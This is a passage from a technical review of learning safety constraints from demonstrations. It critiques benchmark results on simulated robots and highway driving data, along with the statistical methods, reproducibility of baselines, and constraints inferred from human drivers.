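The paper describes the two as comparable, which is fair for the pendulum and the car but not for the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor's problem was a shortcut that replaced the filter with a coarse search over actions for most of training. Without the shortcut, collisions fell to 9.3% and success rose to 87.6%, but training took about 25% longer. Two earlier methods that don't use the reference controller collided on 66% and 75% of quadrotor runs.

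On the pendulum, the network also labelled most states that lead to failure as unsafe, as the theory predicts. The point robot can stop instantly, so failure is unavoidable only inside the obstacle. The network labelled the obstacle unsafe, but also distant areas that the demonstrations didn't cover. Results depended strongly on the labelling threshold, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the systems. The paper suggests choosing the threshold on validation data, but if that means counting collisions, it requires already knowing what counts as a failure.

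### Demonstrators with unknown or different goals

All these comparisons assume that the learner knows the expert's reward. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) drops this assumption with CoCoRL, a method that relies on convexity. If several demonstrators keep their average costs within certain limits, any mixture of their policies does too, whatever the costs are and whatever reward each demonstrator was pursuing. An agent can then pick the mixture that scores highest on its own reward. The paper proves that CoCoRL is safe and that it approaches the best possible performance if the demonstrations are close to optimal. It also proves that inverse reinforcement learning can't guarantee safety, and it tests CoCoRL in small tabular environments and on a continuous driving task.

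*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (MOCI) tries to recover both the shared constraint and each group's preferences from unlabelled demonstrations. The user sets the number of groups. The algorithm estimates the probability that each trajectory came from each group, then adjusts each group's reward weights to match its trajectories. Next, it adds forbidden states with a greedy search like Scobee and Sastry's, and then repeats all three steps.

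The tests used small grids with grass, rocks and forbidden water. Ten demonstrations came from an expert that preferred grass and ten from one that preferred rocks. On a 5-by-5 grid, MOCI's mean squared constraint error was 0.027, compared with 0.36 for MECL and 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues. Modelling the two preferences explains little of MOCI's advantage. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, MOCI's error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, with standard deviations above 0.03. Using two groups improved the likelihood significantly, but only from −203.73 to −203.70 per trajectory.

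MOCI has to list every state, so it doesn't extend to continuous control. It also marked some ordinary cells as forbidden that neither expert had any reason to visit. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also gave it a negative reward weight for both experts. When neither expert enters the water, a shared reward penalty and a shared constraint explain the demonstrations equally well.

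## Robot benchmarks and the reproducibility of results

Researchers can compare a learned constraint with the true one cell by cell on a small grid, but with a robot they usually train a policy on the learned constraint and count how often it breaks the true one. Early papers each used their own constraints and demonstrations, which made their results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues therefore published a shared set of tasks in the paper that introduced VICRL. The set includes small grids, highway driving and five simulated robots, and several later papers reuse the robots.

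### Five robots with a forbidden region

The robots run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each has a single rule, which forbids part of the x-axis.

| Robot | State and action dimensions | Allowed positions | Maximum steps | Source of reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 18; 6 | x ≥ −3 | 1,000 | distance covered, minus a penalty for large actions |
| Ant | 113; 8 | x ≥ −3 | 500 | distance from the origin, plus a bonus for staying balanced |
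| Walker | 18; 6 | x ≥ −3 | 500 | as for HalfCheetah |
| Swimmer | 10; 2 | x ≤ 0.5 | 500 | as for HalfCheetah |
| Pendulum | 4; 1 | x ≥ −0.015 | 100 | balancing, with more reward on the left |

In every task, the forbidden region lies in the direction where reward is easy to earn. Liu, Luo and colleagues chose the boundaries by experiment. They wanted an agent that didn't know the constraint to violate it often, and an agent that knew the constraint to obey it but earn less reward.

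The pendulum has by far the smallest margin. The reward per step is 0.1 when the cart is to the right of zero and rises to 1 at x = −0.01. The forbidden region starts at −0.015, so the best place to balance is a strip 0.005 units wide.

The experts are PPO-Lagrange agents trained on the true constraint, with a cost of 1 for each violating step. Liu, Luo and colleagues ran these agents and kept only the trajectories without violations, so the demonstrations are safe but not necessarily optimal. On some of the easier tasks, the constraint learners earned more reward than the PPO-Lagrange agent. When an expert misses reward because it is undertrained, the missing reward can look like evidence of a constraint.

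### What the two metrics leave out

The benchmark reports the violation rate per trajectory and the feasible reward, which is the reward collected before the first violation. In some places the paper instead describes feasible reward as the reward from trajectories without violations. The pendulum results rule out this second definition, because the GAIL-style method violated the constraint in every run and still has a feasible reward of 0.85.

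A violation rate counts one step over the boundary the same as a whole episode beyond it. *ILCL*, which learns temporal-logic rules, therefore also measures how badly each trajectory breaks the rule. When it transferred a learned rule to new versions of a peg-insertion task, 63.3% of trajectories broke the true rule, but the average severity was very low. A violation rate can also make a policy look too good, because a robot that never moves has a rate of zero.

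Feasible reward penalises a robot for standing still, but a low score can also mean that the robot crossed the constraint boundary early, the learned constraint was too strict, or the policy never learned to walk. A high score doesn't rule out violations, since a robot can collect a lot of reward before it crosses the boundary.

Both metrics describe the policy rather than the constraint. Liu, Luo and colleagues point out that PPO-Lagrange is sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, so a policy may violate the constraint even when the constraint network is correct. They considered constrained policy optimisation, a stricter solver, but say it might not finish training in a reasonable time.

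A learned policy can also match the expert's even when the recovered constraint is wrong. Liu, Luo and colleagues tested this on four 7-by-7 grids, using policy iteration instead of PPO. The classifier, MECL and VICRL mostly learned policies that matched the expert's well, but the constraints they recovered were very different from the true ones. In most settings the recovered constraint set was too large, although MECL and VICRL both include a term meant to keep it small.

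If the expert's route uses 10 of the 49 cells and only 5 are truly forbidden, a learner can forbid all 39 unused cells and still reproduce the route. Its policy will score perfectly on both metrics, but the constraint will fail when the goal moves. For the robots, the paper plots VICRL's predicted cost against the relevant coordinate but gives no numerical error for any method's constraint.

### Results for the four methods

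The first table gives the violation rates after training.

| Robot | Classifier | GAIL-style | MECL | VICRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 47% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 58% | 100% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 84% | 42% | 88% | 59% |

The second gives feasible rewards, with standard deviations.

| Robot | Classifier | GAIL-style | MECL | VICRL |
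| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 870 ± 499 | 3,478 ± 417 | 3,025 ± 1,365 | 3,806 ± 512 |
| Ant | 11,956 ± 1,981 | 7,214 ± 993 | 8,546 ± 1,262 | 13,670 ± 2,512 |
| Pendulum | 5.7 ± 5.6 | 0.85 ± 0.02 | 1.0 ± 1.6 | 6.6 ± 4.5 |
| Walker | 49 ± 4 | 28 ± 1 | 127 ± 52 | 93 ± 94 |
| Swimmer | 142 ± 152 | 578 ± 148 | 64 ± 108 | 191 ± 155 |

No method is best everywhere, as Liu, Luo and colleagues acknowledge. VICRL has the highest reward on three robots, while MECL does better on Walker and the GAIL-style method does better on Swimmer. The GAIL-style method has the lowest or joint-lowest violation rate on four of the five robots, and VICRL on two. The case for VICRL is that it usually combines a fairly low violation rate with a high reward.

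Some of these scores are poor in absolute terms. On the pendulum, no method averaged more than 6.6 points, although a cart that balanced anywhere to the right of zero for a whole episode would earn 10 without a violation. On Walker, the two methods with no violations earned only 28 and 49 points. Subramanian and colleagues later set target rewards of 1,000 to 2,000 for their version of this robot, so policies with scores this low may hardly have walked.

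### Violating demonstrations and noisy dynamics

To imitate the mistakes of real demonstrators, Liu, Luo and colleagues made the expert take random actions during recording until 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories violated the constraint. As the share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward. The classifier and the GAIL-style method degraded most. MECL was the most robust, although its performance also dropped sharply at 80%. It also performed better than the GAIL-style method in Hugessen and colleagues' test with flawed demonstrations.

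Random mistakes are a fairly mild test because they are unrelated to reward. A driver who speeds only when late breaks the limit exactly when doing so increases reward, which gives the learner misleading evidence about whether the limit exists. The percentages are also calculated over trajectories, so they don't show whether a typical bad demonstration contains one violating step or hundreds.

In a separate test, Liu, Luo and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the robots' state at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. The methods generally tolerated noise below about 0.1. Moderate noise helped MECL and the classifier, which learned stricter constraints and violated the true constraint less often. Gaurav and colleagues saw a similar effect on a grid, where a little slipping made ISCL's constraint more accurate.

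The size of the tasks may explain the threshold. If the noise affects the robot's position and accumulates, a standard deviation of 0.1 per step becomes about 3.2 units over 1,000 steps, roughly the distance from the origin to HalfCheetah's boundary. With 0.01 per step, the total is about 0.3 units.

Noise of 0.1 is very large for the pendulum, since a single draw would move a cart from zero past −0.015 about 44% of the time. Xu and Liu used this much noise in their robot tests, and Subramanian and colleagues used twice as much. If both teams kept the same boundary, the cart could stay safe only by balancing far to the right, where the reward is low. This may be why all methods performed so badly on the pendulum in both papers.

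### Different results for MECL

MECL is the most common baseline in this field, and its results vary widely between papers.

| | Anwar and colleagues | Liu, Luo and colleagues | Gaurav and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | matched the expert | 40% of runs violated | constraint error 0.35 ± 0.17 |
| Ant | matched the expert | no violations | constraint error 0.41 ± 0.00 |
| Boundary | −3 | −3 | −1 |
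| Constraint network's input | full state and action | full state and action | one coordinate |
| Seeds | 10 | 5 | 5 |

MECL's error on Ant in the last column is about that of a network that allows everything.

Part of the disagreement comes from the measurements. Anwar and colleagues count violations per time step, whereas the benchmark counts trajectories that contain a violation. If a policy crosses the boundary in 40% of runs but spends 5% of the time steps in those runs beyond it, its violation rate is 40% by the benchmark's measure and 2% per step. On a training curve, 2% would look close to the expert's result. The rewards also differ, because the benchmark penalises large actions on HalfCheetah.

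The failure on Ant needs another explanation, because the constraint network received only the relevant coordinate, which should have made its task easier. Gaurav and colleagues say they used the original settings except for those shared across their experiments, but the published values differ a great deal.

| Setting | Ant, original | Ant, re-run | HalfCheetah, original | HalfCheetah, re-run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
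| Starting λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate for λ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate for the policy | 0.00003 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Learning rate for the constraint network | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Constraint updates per policy step, at most | 10 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Hidden units in the constraint network | 40, 40 | 64, 64 | 20 | 64, 64 |

On Ant, the learning rate of the multiplier λ was 100 times lower than in the original. The constraint network had half as many updates and a learning rate 20 times lower, while the policy's learning rate was about 17 times higher. Slow learning of the multiplier mainly affects the policy, but slow learning of the constraint network could directly cause the large constraint error.

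The demonstrations are another possible cause. Gaurav and colleagues' experts could violate the constraint up to a positive budget, while MECL ran with a budget of zero. Since the error on Ant was about the same for all five seeds, the settings or the data are a more likely cause than chance. Running the original settings on the new demonstrations and the new settings on the original ones could separate these two causes.

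Different code is a less likely explanation, since Gaurav and colleagues adapted their baselines from the code that Anwar and colleagues released. Tuning probably matters more. Anwar and colleagues ran hyperparameter sweeps and chose different values for each robot, but all methods in the benchmark use the same settings, with three hidden layers of 64 units and learning rates based on the earlier MECL work. Researchers who tune their own method will usually report better results for it than later researchers who use it as a baseline.

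These re-runs are also less independent than they look. All four ISCL authors co-wrote the benchmark, and Liu also co-wrote the later papers on UAICRL and CA-ICRL. Hugessen and colleagues provide a more independent check. Even with flawed demonstrations, their MECL runs on HalfCheetah had fewer violations than the benchmark's runs with clean demonstrations.

### Five seeds and an average of p-values

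The benchmark uses five random seeds to train each method on a robot. A seed determines the starting weights and the random choices during training, so each seed produces a different policy. Testing one policy many times gives a precise estimate of how that policy behaves but doesn't show what another seed would have produced.

VICRL's reward on Walker is 93 ± 94, so its standard deviation is about as large as its mean. Runs split evenly between rewards of 0 and 187 would give nearly the same figures, and the mean would describe neither group. Anwar and colleagues instead report standard errors over ten seeds, which are about a third of the standard deviation, so the two papers' error ranges aren't comparable.

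The ± values for the benchmark's violation rates appear to be variances of a single yes-or-no outcome. The rates 0.40, 0.59 and 0.07 have ± values of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.07, which are close to p(1 − p), the variance of such an outcome with probability p. If Liu, Luo and colleagues calculated them this way, "40% ± 24" doesn't mean that MECL's seeds ranged from about 16% to 64%.

#### A possible explanation for the HalfCheetah result

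To compare methods, Liu, Luo and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which asks whether one set of results tends to be higher than another when the results come in pairs. They applied it to 100 runs for each seed and averaged the five p-values. (The appendix tables with the full results mention 50 runs instead.)

For violations on HalfCheetah, the p-value for MECL against VICRL is 1.52 × 10⁻²³. With the usual normal approximation, the test gives this value when all 100 pairs differ in the same direction. Since VICRL's violation rate was 0%, MECL's policy would have to break the constraint in all 100 runs, but its average violation rate was 40%.

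Both numbers make sense if two of MECL's five policies always broke the constraint and the other three never did. Those three would be no different from VICRL, leaving the test no differences to compare, and may have been left out of the average. Liu, Luo and colleagues don't publish results for each seed, so this is only an inference. If it is right, MECL usually learned the constraint on HalfCheetah but sometimes failed completely, which fits the original paper better than a typical policy that fails 40% of the time.

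It would also make the comparison much weaker. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.44 for two failures in five with MECL and none in five with VICRL. The value of 10⁻²³ shows that particular trained policies behave differently, not that one algorithm is more reliable than the other.

#### Problems with averaging

An average of p-values is hard to interpret even when the individual tests are sound. On Walker, the classifier and the GAIL-style method both have a violation rate of 0%, but their p-values against VICRL are 0.0000001 and 0.077. A single violation, too rare to appear in a rounded rate, could cause this gap, because a seed in which only one pair differs has a p-value of 0.32. That value dominates the average however small the others are.

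The main results table also marks the classifier's 47% violation rate on HalfCheetah as significantly higher than VICRL's at the 5% level, although the listed p-value is 0.079.

A better analysis would treat each trained policy as one observation and report the result for every seed. More seeds would also help. With 20 per method, 8 failures for one method and none for another would give a p-value of about 0.003. Liu, Luo and colleagues report that one seed takes 2 to 4 hours on a robot task, so running 20 seeds for all four methods on all five robots would take 800 to 1,600 machine-hours. Hugessen and colleagues also used only five seeds, but combined results across robots and reported several summary measures, which makes their conclusions less dependent on one unusual run.

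### Comparing scores across papers

Scores for the same robot vary too much between papers to form a single ranking. The best reward on Walker is 127 in the benchmark, 400 in Xu and Liu's noisy version and 1,858 in the experiments by Baert and colleagues. Differences this large could come from different rewards, noise levels or policy training as easily as from better constraint inference.

Comparisons within a paper are more informative than comparisons across papers. Hugessen and colleagues' simpler method and CA-ICRL each improved on MECL in their own papers' tests, but the papers used different conditions and baselines, so the results don't show which of the two is better.

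Some newer papers test on different tasks. *ILCL* (2025) used two navigation problems, wiping a surface, and inserting a peg into a shallow hole. It ran ten seeds for navigation and five for the other tasks, then transferred each learned constraint to several new environments. It includes a baseline called ICRL, which it describes as maximum-likelihood constraint inference, a description that fits MECL.

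In those environments, every baseline broke the true rule on more than 85.9% of trajectories, except for one imitation method on the wiping task, where it often got stuck at the start. These results are weak evidence of how well MECL learns ordinary constraints, because rules such as avoiding blue regions until reaching a green one depend on past states, which φ(s,a) doesn't take into account. ICRL earned high rewards while learning the wiping and peg tasks, but it did so by ignoring the constraints.

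*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) uses human demonstrations, which avoids testing on demonstrations from the same kind of agent that later learns from them. MECL's poor results there come from only three seeds, too few to show how often its training fails. The paper's code and demonstrations are public, so other researchers could add seeds without recording new data.

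## Speed, distance and lane constraints from highway driving data

Human drivers follow many unwritten rules, such as leaving more room behind a truck, so driving is a natural use for constraint inference. Researchers have tried it on two sets of drone recordings of German motorways. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) covers ordinary motorway traffic, while *The exiD Dataset* (Moers, Vater and colleagues, 2022) covers places where vehicles interact more, such as slip roads.

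Liu, Luo and colleagues take only the surrounding traffic from highD. They impose their own speed limit and minimum distance and train artificial drivers to obey them, so they can check a learned policy against the true constraints. Gaurav and colleagues learn from the human drivers themselves. This is closer to the real application, but nobody knows what constraints those drivers were obeying, so the learned constraints can't be checked against them.

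### Turning recorded traffic into an environment

For the benchmark, Liu, Luo and colleagues cut the highD recordings into 3,041 scenarios of fewer than 1,000 time steps each. Each episode uses a randomly chosen scenario, in which the agent controls one car, starting at a speed taken from the recording. The car has to reach the end of the road within a time limit without hitting another car or leaving the road. The agent observes 76 features, such as its own speed and the distances to nearby vehicles, and outputs two continuous actions. The constraint network receives all 78 numbers and must learn which feature is relevant to the constraint.

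The other cars replay their recorded paths, so within a scenario they do the same thing every time, whatever the agent does. Liu, Luo and colleagues still call the environment stochastic because the agent can't predict which scenario it will get or how the drivers in it will behave.

This makes slowing down more dangerous than it is on a real road. Suppose the next car is 20 metres behind, and the agent drives 4 m/s slower than the person who drove its car in the recording. The car behind will hit the agent's car after 5 seconds, whereas a real driver would brake or change lanes. Subramanian and colleagues list the difficulty of simulating traffic faithfully as a limitation of their method, and see it as a reason to learn from recorded data alone.

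### Choosing limits that an agent can obey

The benchmark's speed limit is 40 m/s (144 km/h) and its minimum distance is 20 metres. Liu, Luo and colleagues chose these values the same way they chose the robots' boundaries, by comparing an agent that knew the limit with one that didn't. They also tried stricter, more realistic limits.

With speed limits of 30 and 35 m/s, the violation rate stayed high even for the agent that knew the limit. Many cars start an episode above these limits, because the average speed in highD is about 30 m/s and the motorways have no general speed limit. A trajectory that starts too fast counts as a violation whatever the agent does next.

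Minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres failed for a different reason. The 60 metres came from the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front, applied at 30 m/s. The agent that knew the limit often left the road to keep such a large gap, and drove poorly overall. Replayed traffic may be part of the problem, since the agent can't safely fall back if the car behind doesn't make room.

The 20 metres that remained is a gap of only 0.67 seconds at 30 m/s. A driver who takes one second to react covers 30 metres before braking, so even a perfectly recovered constraint still allows dangerous tailgating. This doesn't matter for comparing algorithms, but a low violation rate on this task isn't evidence of safe driving.

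### Violations and reward under the imposed limits

The demonstrations come from PPO-Lagrange agents trained with the true limit, as in the robot tasks, and exclude trajectories with violations. The table gives the test results, with feasible reward followed by its standard deviation.

| Method | Speed limit: violations | Speed limit: reward | Distance limit: violations | Distance limit: reward |
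| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 33% | −0.3 ± 11.2 | 33% | 3.8 ± 11.3 |
| GAIL-style | 14% | −19.1 ± 3.0 | 19% | −17.0 ± 3.3 |
| MECL | 31% | 1.0 ± 11.5 | 41% | 2.2 ± 10.5 |
| VICRL | 24% | −0.9 ± 11.8 | 31% | 4.6 ± 11.7 |

The GAIL-style method had the fewest violations but by far the lowest reward, because its cars left the road much more often than cars trained with the other methods. Liu, Luo and colleagues conclude that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce a much worse policy.

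The form of the penalty suggests a more specific explanation. The GAIL-style method adds log φ to the reward at each step. This term is never positive, so adding it over more steps can only lower the total. At φ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 per step, or 69 over 100 extra steps. If leaving the road ends the episode, an agent can avoid these penalties by driving off early, which also gives it less time to break the speed or distance limit. The robot results fit this explanation, since the GAIL-style method had the lowest reward of the four methods on Walker and the pendulum, the two tasks in which an episode ends when the robot or pole falls.

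VICRL had the next fewest violations on both tasks. Its reward was the highest under the distance limit but slightly below that of MECL and the classifier under the speed limit. All these differences are small compared with the spread. The benchmark used only three seeds for driving because each took 10 to 12 hours. With three policies per method, a rank test can't reach the 5% level, since the p-value would be 0.10 even if all three VICRL policies had fewer violations than all three MECL policies.

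None of the methods reliably prevented collisions. They were a particular problem under the distance limit, which is surprising because the limit is meant to keep cars apart. The replayed traffic may again be a cause, because an agent that brakes to restore its distance from the car ahead may be hit from behind.

In another test, the expert obeyed both limits. The learned policies broke them about as often as before but earned significantly less reward. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, since an agent that must obey two limits has fewer ways to earn reward.

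#### Episodes that start with a violation

Baert and colleagues found that even with the more lenient limits, the car sometimes breaks the limit in its first state, so not even an expert trained on the true constraint can bring violations to zero.

The benchmark doesn't report the share of such episodes, but the GAIL-style results give a rough upper bound of 14% under the speed limit and 19% under the distance limit, since no policy can avoid these violations. If the share under the speed limit were the full 14%, VICRL would have broken the limit in about 12% of the remaining episodes and MECL in about 20%. That gap would be proportionally larger than the one between their raw rates of 24% and 31%.

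Illegal starts may also make the constraint easier to learn. The demonstrations were filtered to exclude all violations, so they never show a car above 40 m/s. If the learner trains on the full set of scenarios, some of its episodes start above that speed. The constraint network can then learn to lower φ there from this difference between the two datasets, even if speeding earns no extra reward. The difference comes from the filtering, not from the expert choosing to give up reward.

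### Later methods under the same limits

Baert and colleagues tested their causal-entropy method on both tasks with ten seeds. In their training curves, it outperformed the GAIL-style method, MECL and VICRL by a large margin. They say this is unsurprising because traffic is highly random and their method is designed for random environments. But their method also outperformed MECL on several robots with deterministic dynamics, so the highway results alone don't show that its treatment of randomness caused the improvement.

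Their violation rates aren't comparable with the benchmark's, because they measure the share of time steps in violation and stop a test run at its first violation. Suppose 10% of runs start with a violation and another 20% first break the limit at step 100. The rate is 100% for each run in the first group and 1% for each in the second, so the average over all runs is 10.2%. The benchmark's measure, which counts runs with any violation, would give 30%. The per-step measure therefore mostly reflects runs that start with a violation, which no method can prevent, and gives little weight to limits broken later in the drive.

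The settings for the speed task also make it unclear how much the method learned. The multipliers start at 1 and have a learning rate of 0.000001 over 50 iterations. As described, the method takes one gradient step on the multipliers per iteration, and the discounted total of a feature between 0 and 1 can't exceed 100, so a multiplier can change by at most 0.005 during the whole run. The network that computes the features has the same learning rate, so it would have to do nearly all the learning in very small steps. A plot of the learned cost against speed would show whether it did.

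Subramanian and colleagues ran CA-ICRL, their confidence-aware method, 50 times on the same two tasks at a 70% confidence level. It had fewer violations and higher reward than the benchmark's four methods. The driving experiments took 95 hours on average.

VICRL's 24% violation rate on the benchmark's speed task also meets the 30% standard used on the robots to confirm the 70% confidence level, even though VICRL has no confidence level. Violation rates are an even weaker check here because some episodes start in violation of the limit, so a policy can violate it even when the learned constraint is strict enough.

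Subramanian and colleagues also use driving to explain the purpose of a confidence level, but their example reverses the inequality. They write that at 90% confidence, the true minimum safe gap is at least as large as the learned gap 90% of the time. If the true minimum is 50 metres, a learned gap of 40 metres fits that description but is unsafe. The learned gap must be at least as large as the true minimum for the learned constraint to be at least as strict as the true one.

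Xu and Liu's UAICRL also earned the most reward in its own highway test. Each of these three methods beat roughly the same older baselines, but their papers don't compare them with one another. The newer methods covered in earlier sections, *ILCL* (2025), SafeQIL (2026) and CF-KKT (2026), add little evidence about highway driving because they were demonstrated mainly on navigation, manipulation and simulated robots.

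### Following distances learned from human drivers

Gaurav and colleagues built a simpler environment from about 100 human trajectories from a single highD scenario. The agent starts at one end of the road and must reach the other without colliding. It controls only its acceleration. Its state has 14 features, but the constraint network receives only two, the car's speed and its centre-to-centre distance from the car ahead.

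ISCL, MECL and the GAIL-style method all learned constraints that require a larger gap to the vehicle ahead at higher speeds. The table compares these gaps with the two-second rule.

| Speed | Two-second rule | ISCL | MECL and GAIL-style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 60–80 m | 60–80 m |
| 40 m/s | 80 m | 125–150 m | 160–180 m |

Dividing distance by speed gives a time gap of roughly 3 to 4 seconds for ISCL and up to 4.5 seconds for the other two methods. Part of the difference from the two-second rule arises because the learned distances include half the length of each car. But if both cars are 4.5 metres long, ISCL's bumper-to-bumper gap is still 2.8 to 3.8 seconds at the lower speed and 3.0 to 3.6 seconds at the higher one.

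ISCL's constraint looks the most sensible of the three. MECL and the GAIL-style method also assign a high cost to some very large gaps, which no safety rule would forbid. The human drivers' recorded states also overlap less with ISCL's high-cost region. Gaurav and colleagues attribute this to the part of ISCL's constraint step that keeps the expert's cost within budget. The agreement between the three methods at 20 m/s is some evidence that the result comes from the data, but they all used the same drivers, two inputs and reward.

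#### A minimum gap or an ordinary one

It is less clear that drivers refuse to follow at less than 3 to 4.5 seconds. Some of the recorded drivers entered the high-cost regions. The plots mark every combination of speed and gap that occurred but not how often, so we can't tell from them whether such short gaps were common. The benchmark's illegal starts also suggest that some drivers follow more closely. If some of these starts involve distances under 20 metres, those drivers were following at less than 0.67 seconds, assuming they drove at the average speed.

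Ordinary traffic can produce the learned gaps even if drivers follow no distance rule. If 1,000 vehicles an hour pass along a lane, they are 3.6 seconds apart on average. Flows of 800 and 1,200 vehicles an hour give 4.5 and 3 seconds, which is the range the three methods learned. Distance also grows with speed at a fixed flow, because a faster car travels further in the same time. The learned boundary could therefore describe typical spacing in moderate traffic at least as well as it describes a safety margin. Repeating the inference on a busier recording could separate the two, because a safety margin should stay about the same while typical spacing would shrink.

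ISCL is a method for soft constraints, but its budget on this task was only 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.99. A driver who spends the first 100 steps in a region with a cost of 1 per step has a discounted cost of about 63. If one driver in 100 does this and the rest incur no cost, the average is 0.63, more than six times the budget. A budget of 0.1 is therefore appropriate only if human drivers almost never break their own rule. Researchers who train their own experts can choose the budget to match the demonstrations, but with human drivers they know neither the constraint nor the right budget.

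#### What two inputs leave out

The constraint network receives only speed and gap, so it can only learn rules about those two quantities. It can't learn that drivers leave more room behind trucks, one of the examples Liu, Luo and colleagues give of a rule worth learning. If drivers keep 50 metres behind cars and 80 metres behind trucks at the same speed, the network has to use a single boundary for both.

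The network also has no information about the speed of the car ahead, so it gives the same φ to a driver 40 metres behind a slower car and a driver 40 metres behind a car at the same speed. If the slower car is 10 m/s slower, the first driver will reach it in 4 seconds, while the second may stay at that distance safely for the whole journey.

The benchmark avoids this restriction by supplying every feature, but it reports only how the resulting policies drove. It plots the learned constraints for the robots but not for the highway tasks. A useful next test would be to give the network all the features under an imposed limit, then check whether φ falls at 40 m/s or 20 metres and stays the same when irrelevant features change.

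### A lane-change constraint from exiD

For lane changes, Gaurav and colleagues selected about 1,000 trajectories from five exiD scenarios. In each trajectory, a driver makes a single lane change with no other vehicle nearby. The state is the signed distance d from the car to the centre line of the target lane, and the action is the car's lateral velocity v. The distance d is positive on one side of the centre line and negative on the other, so the car moves towards the line when v and d have opposite signs.

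ISCL assigned high costs where v and d have the same sign, meaning the car is moving away from the target lane. The learned constraint is strict far from the lane and disappears close to it. At d = 10 metres, the car must move towards the lane at 1 m/s or more, while at d = 2.5 metres it may move in either direction at any speed. The GAIL-style method produced a blurred constraint that forbade some of what the human drivers did, and MECL found no reasonable constraint.

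Gaurav and colleagues consider ISCL's result reasonable because it matches what a lane change requires. This match is also a weakness, because moving towards the target lane is the task itself. If the reward already favours reaching that lane, an unconstrained agent won't move away from it, so the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations need not forbid moving away.

Human drivers are more likely to restrict how quickly they change lanes. An agent that can set its lateral velocity to 2.5 m/s crosses a 3.75-metre lane in 1.5 seconds, an alarming swerve at motorway speed. A constraint that explained human behaviour should limit such movements, but the learned one allows any lateral velocity within 2.5 metres of the target, which covers most of the manoeuvre.

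The constraint may be least reliable where it is strictest, at 10 metres from the target. A single lane change normally starts about one lane's width away, so the data probably include few demonstrations at 10 metres, and the network may be extrapolating.

Removing the other vehicles simplifies the problem but eliminates its most important constraint. A driver changing lanes mainly has to judge whether there is enough room and how fast the cars in the next lane are approaching, and a dataset without those cars contains no evidence about either.

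### When the driver's reward is a guess

The researchers wrote the reward for the benchmark's trained drivers, so the learner can use the exact reward those drivers were trained on. For human drivers, researchers have to guess the reward, and any of it the drivers seem to give up can look like evidence of a constraint.

Suppose the assumed reward favours reaching the end of the road sooner, and a driver is 100 metres behind a car doing 30 m/s. Closing the gap to 60 metres would get the driver there 1.3 seconds earlier. An agent that maximises the assumed reward would close the gap, but most people wouldn't bother. The learner accounts for this difference by putting a cost on gaps below 100 metres, which makes the driver's indifference to a tiny gain look like caution.

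Similarly, the method can infer a speed limit from drivers who go slowly to save fuel. If an engineer then reuses the learned constraint in a car whose passenger is in a hurry, the fuel preference will limit the car's speed as if it were a safety rule.

As in the multi-task methods, demonstrations with different rewards would help, here from drivers with different reasons to hurry. But drone recordings show only how people drive, such as how closely they follow and how fast they change lanes, and not why they are hurrying.
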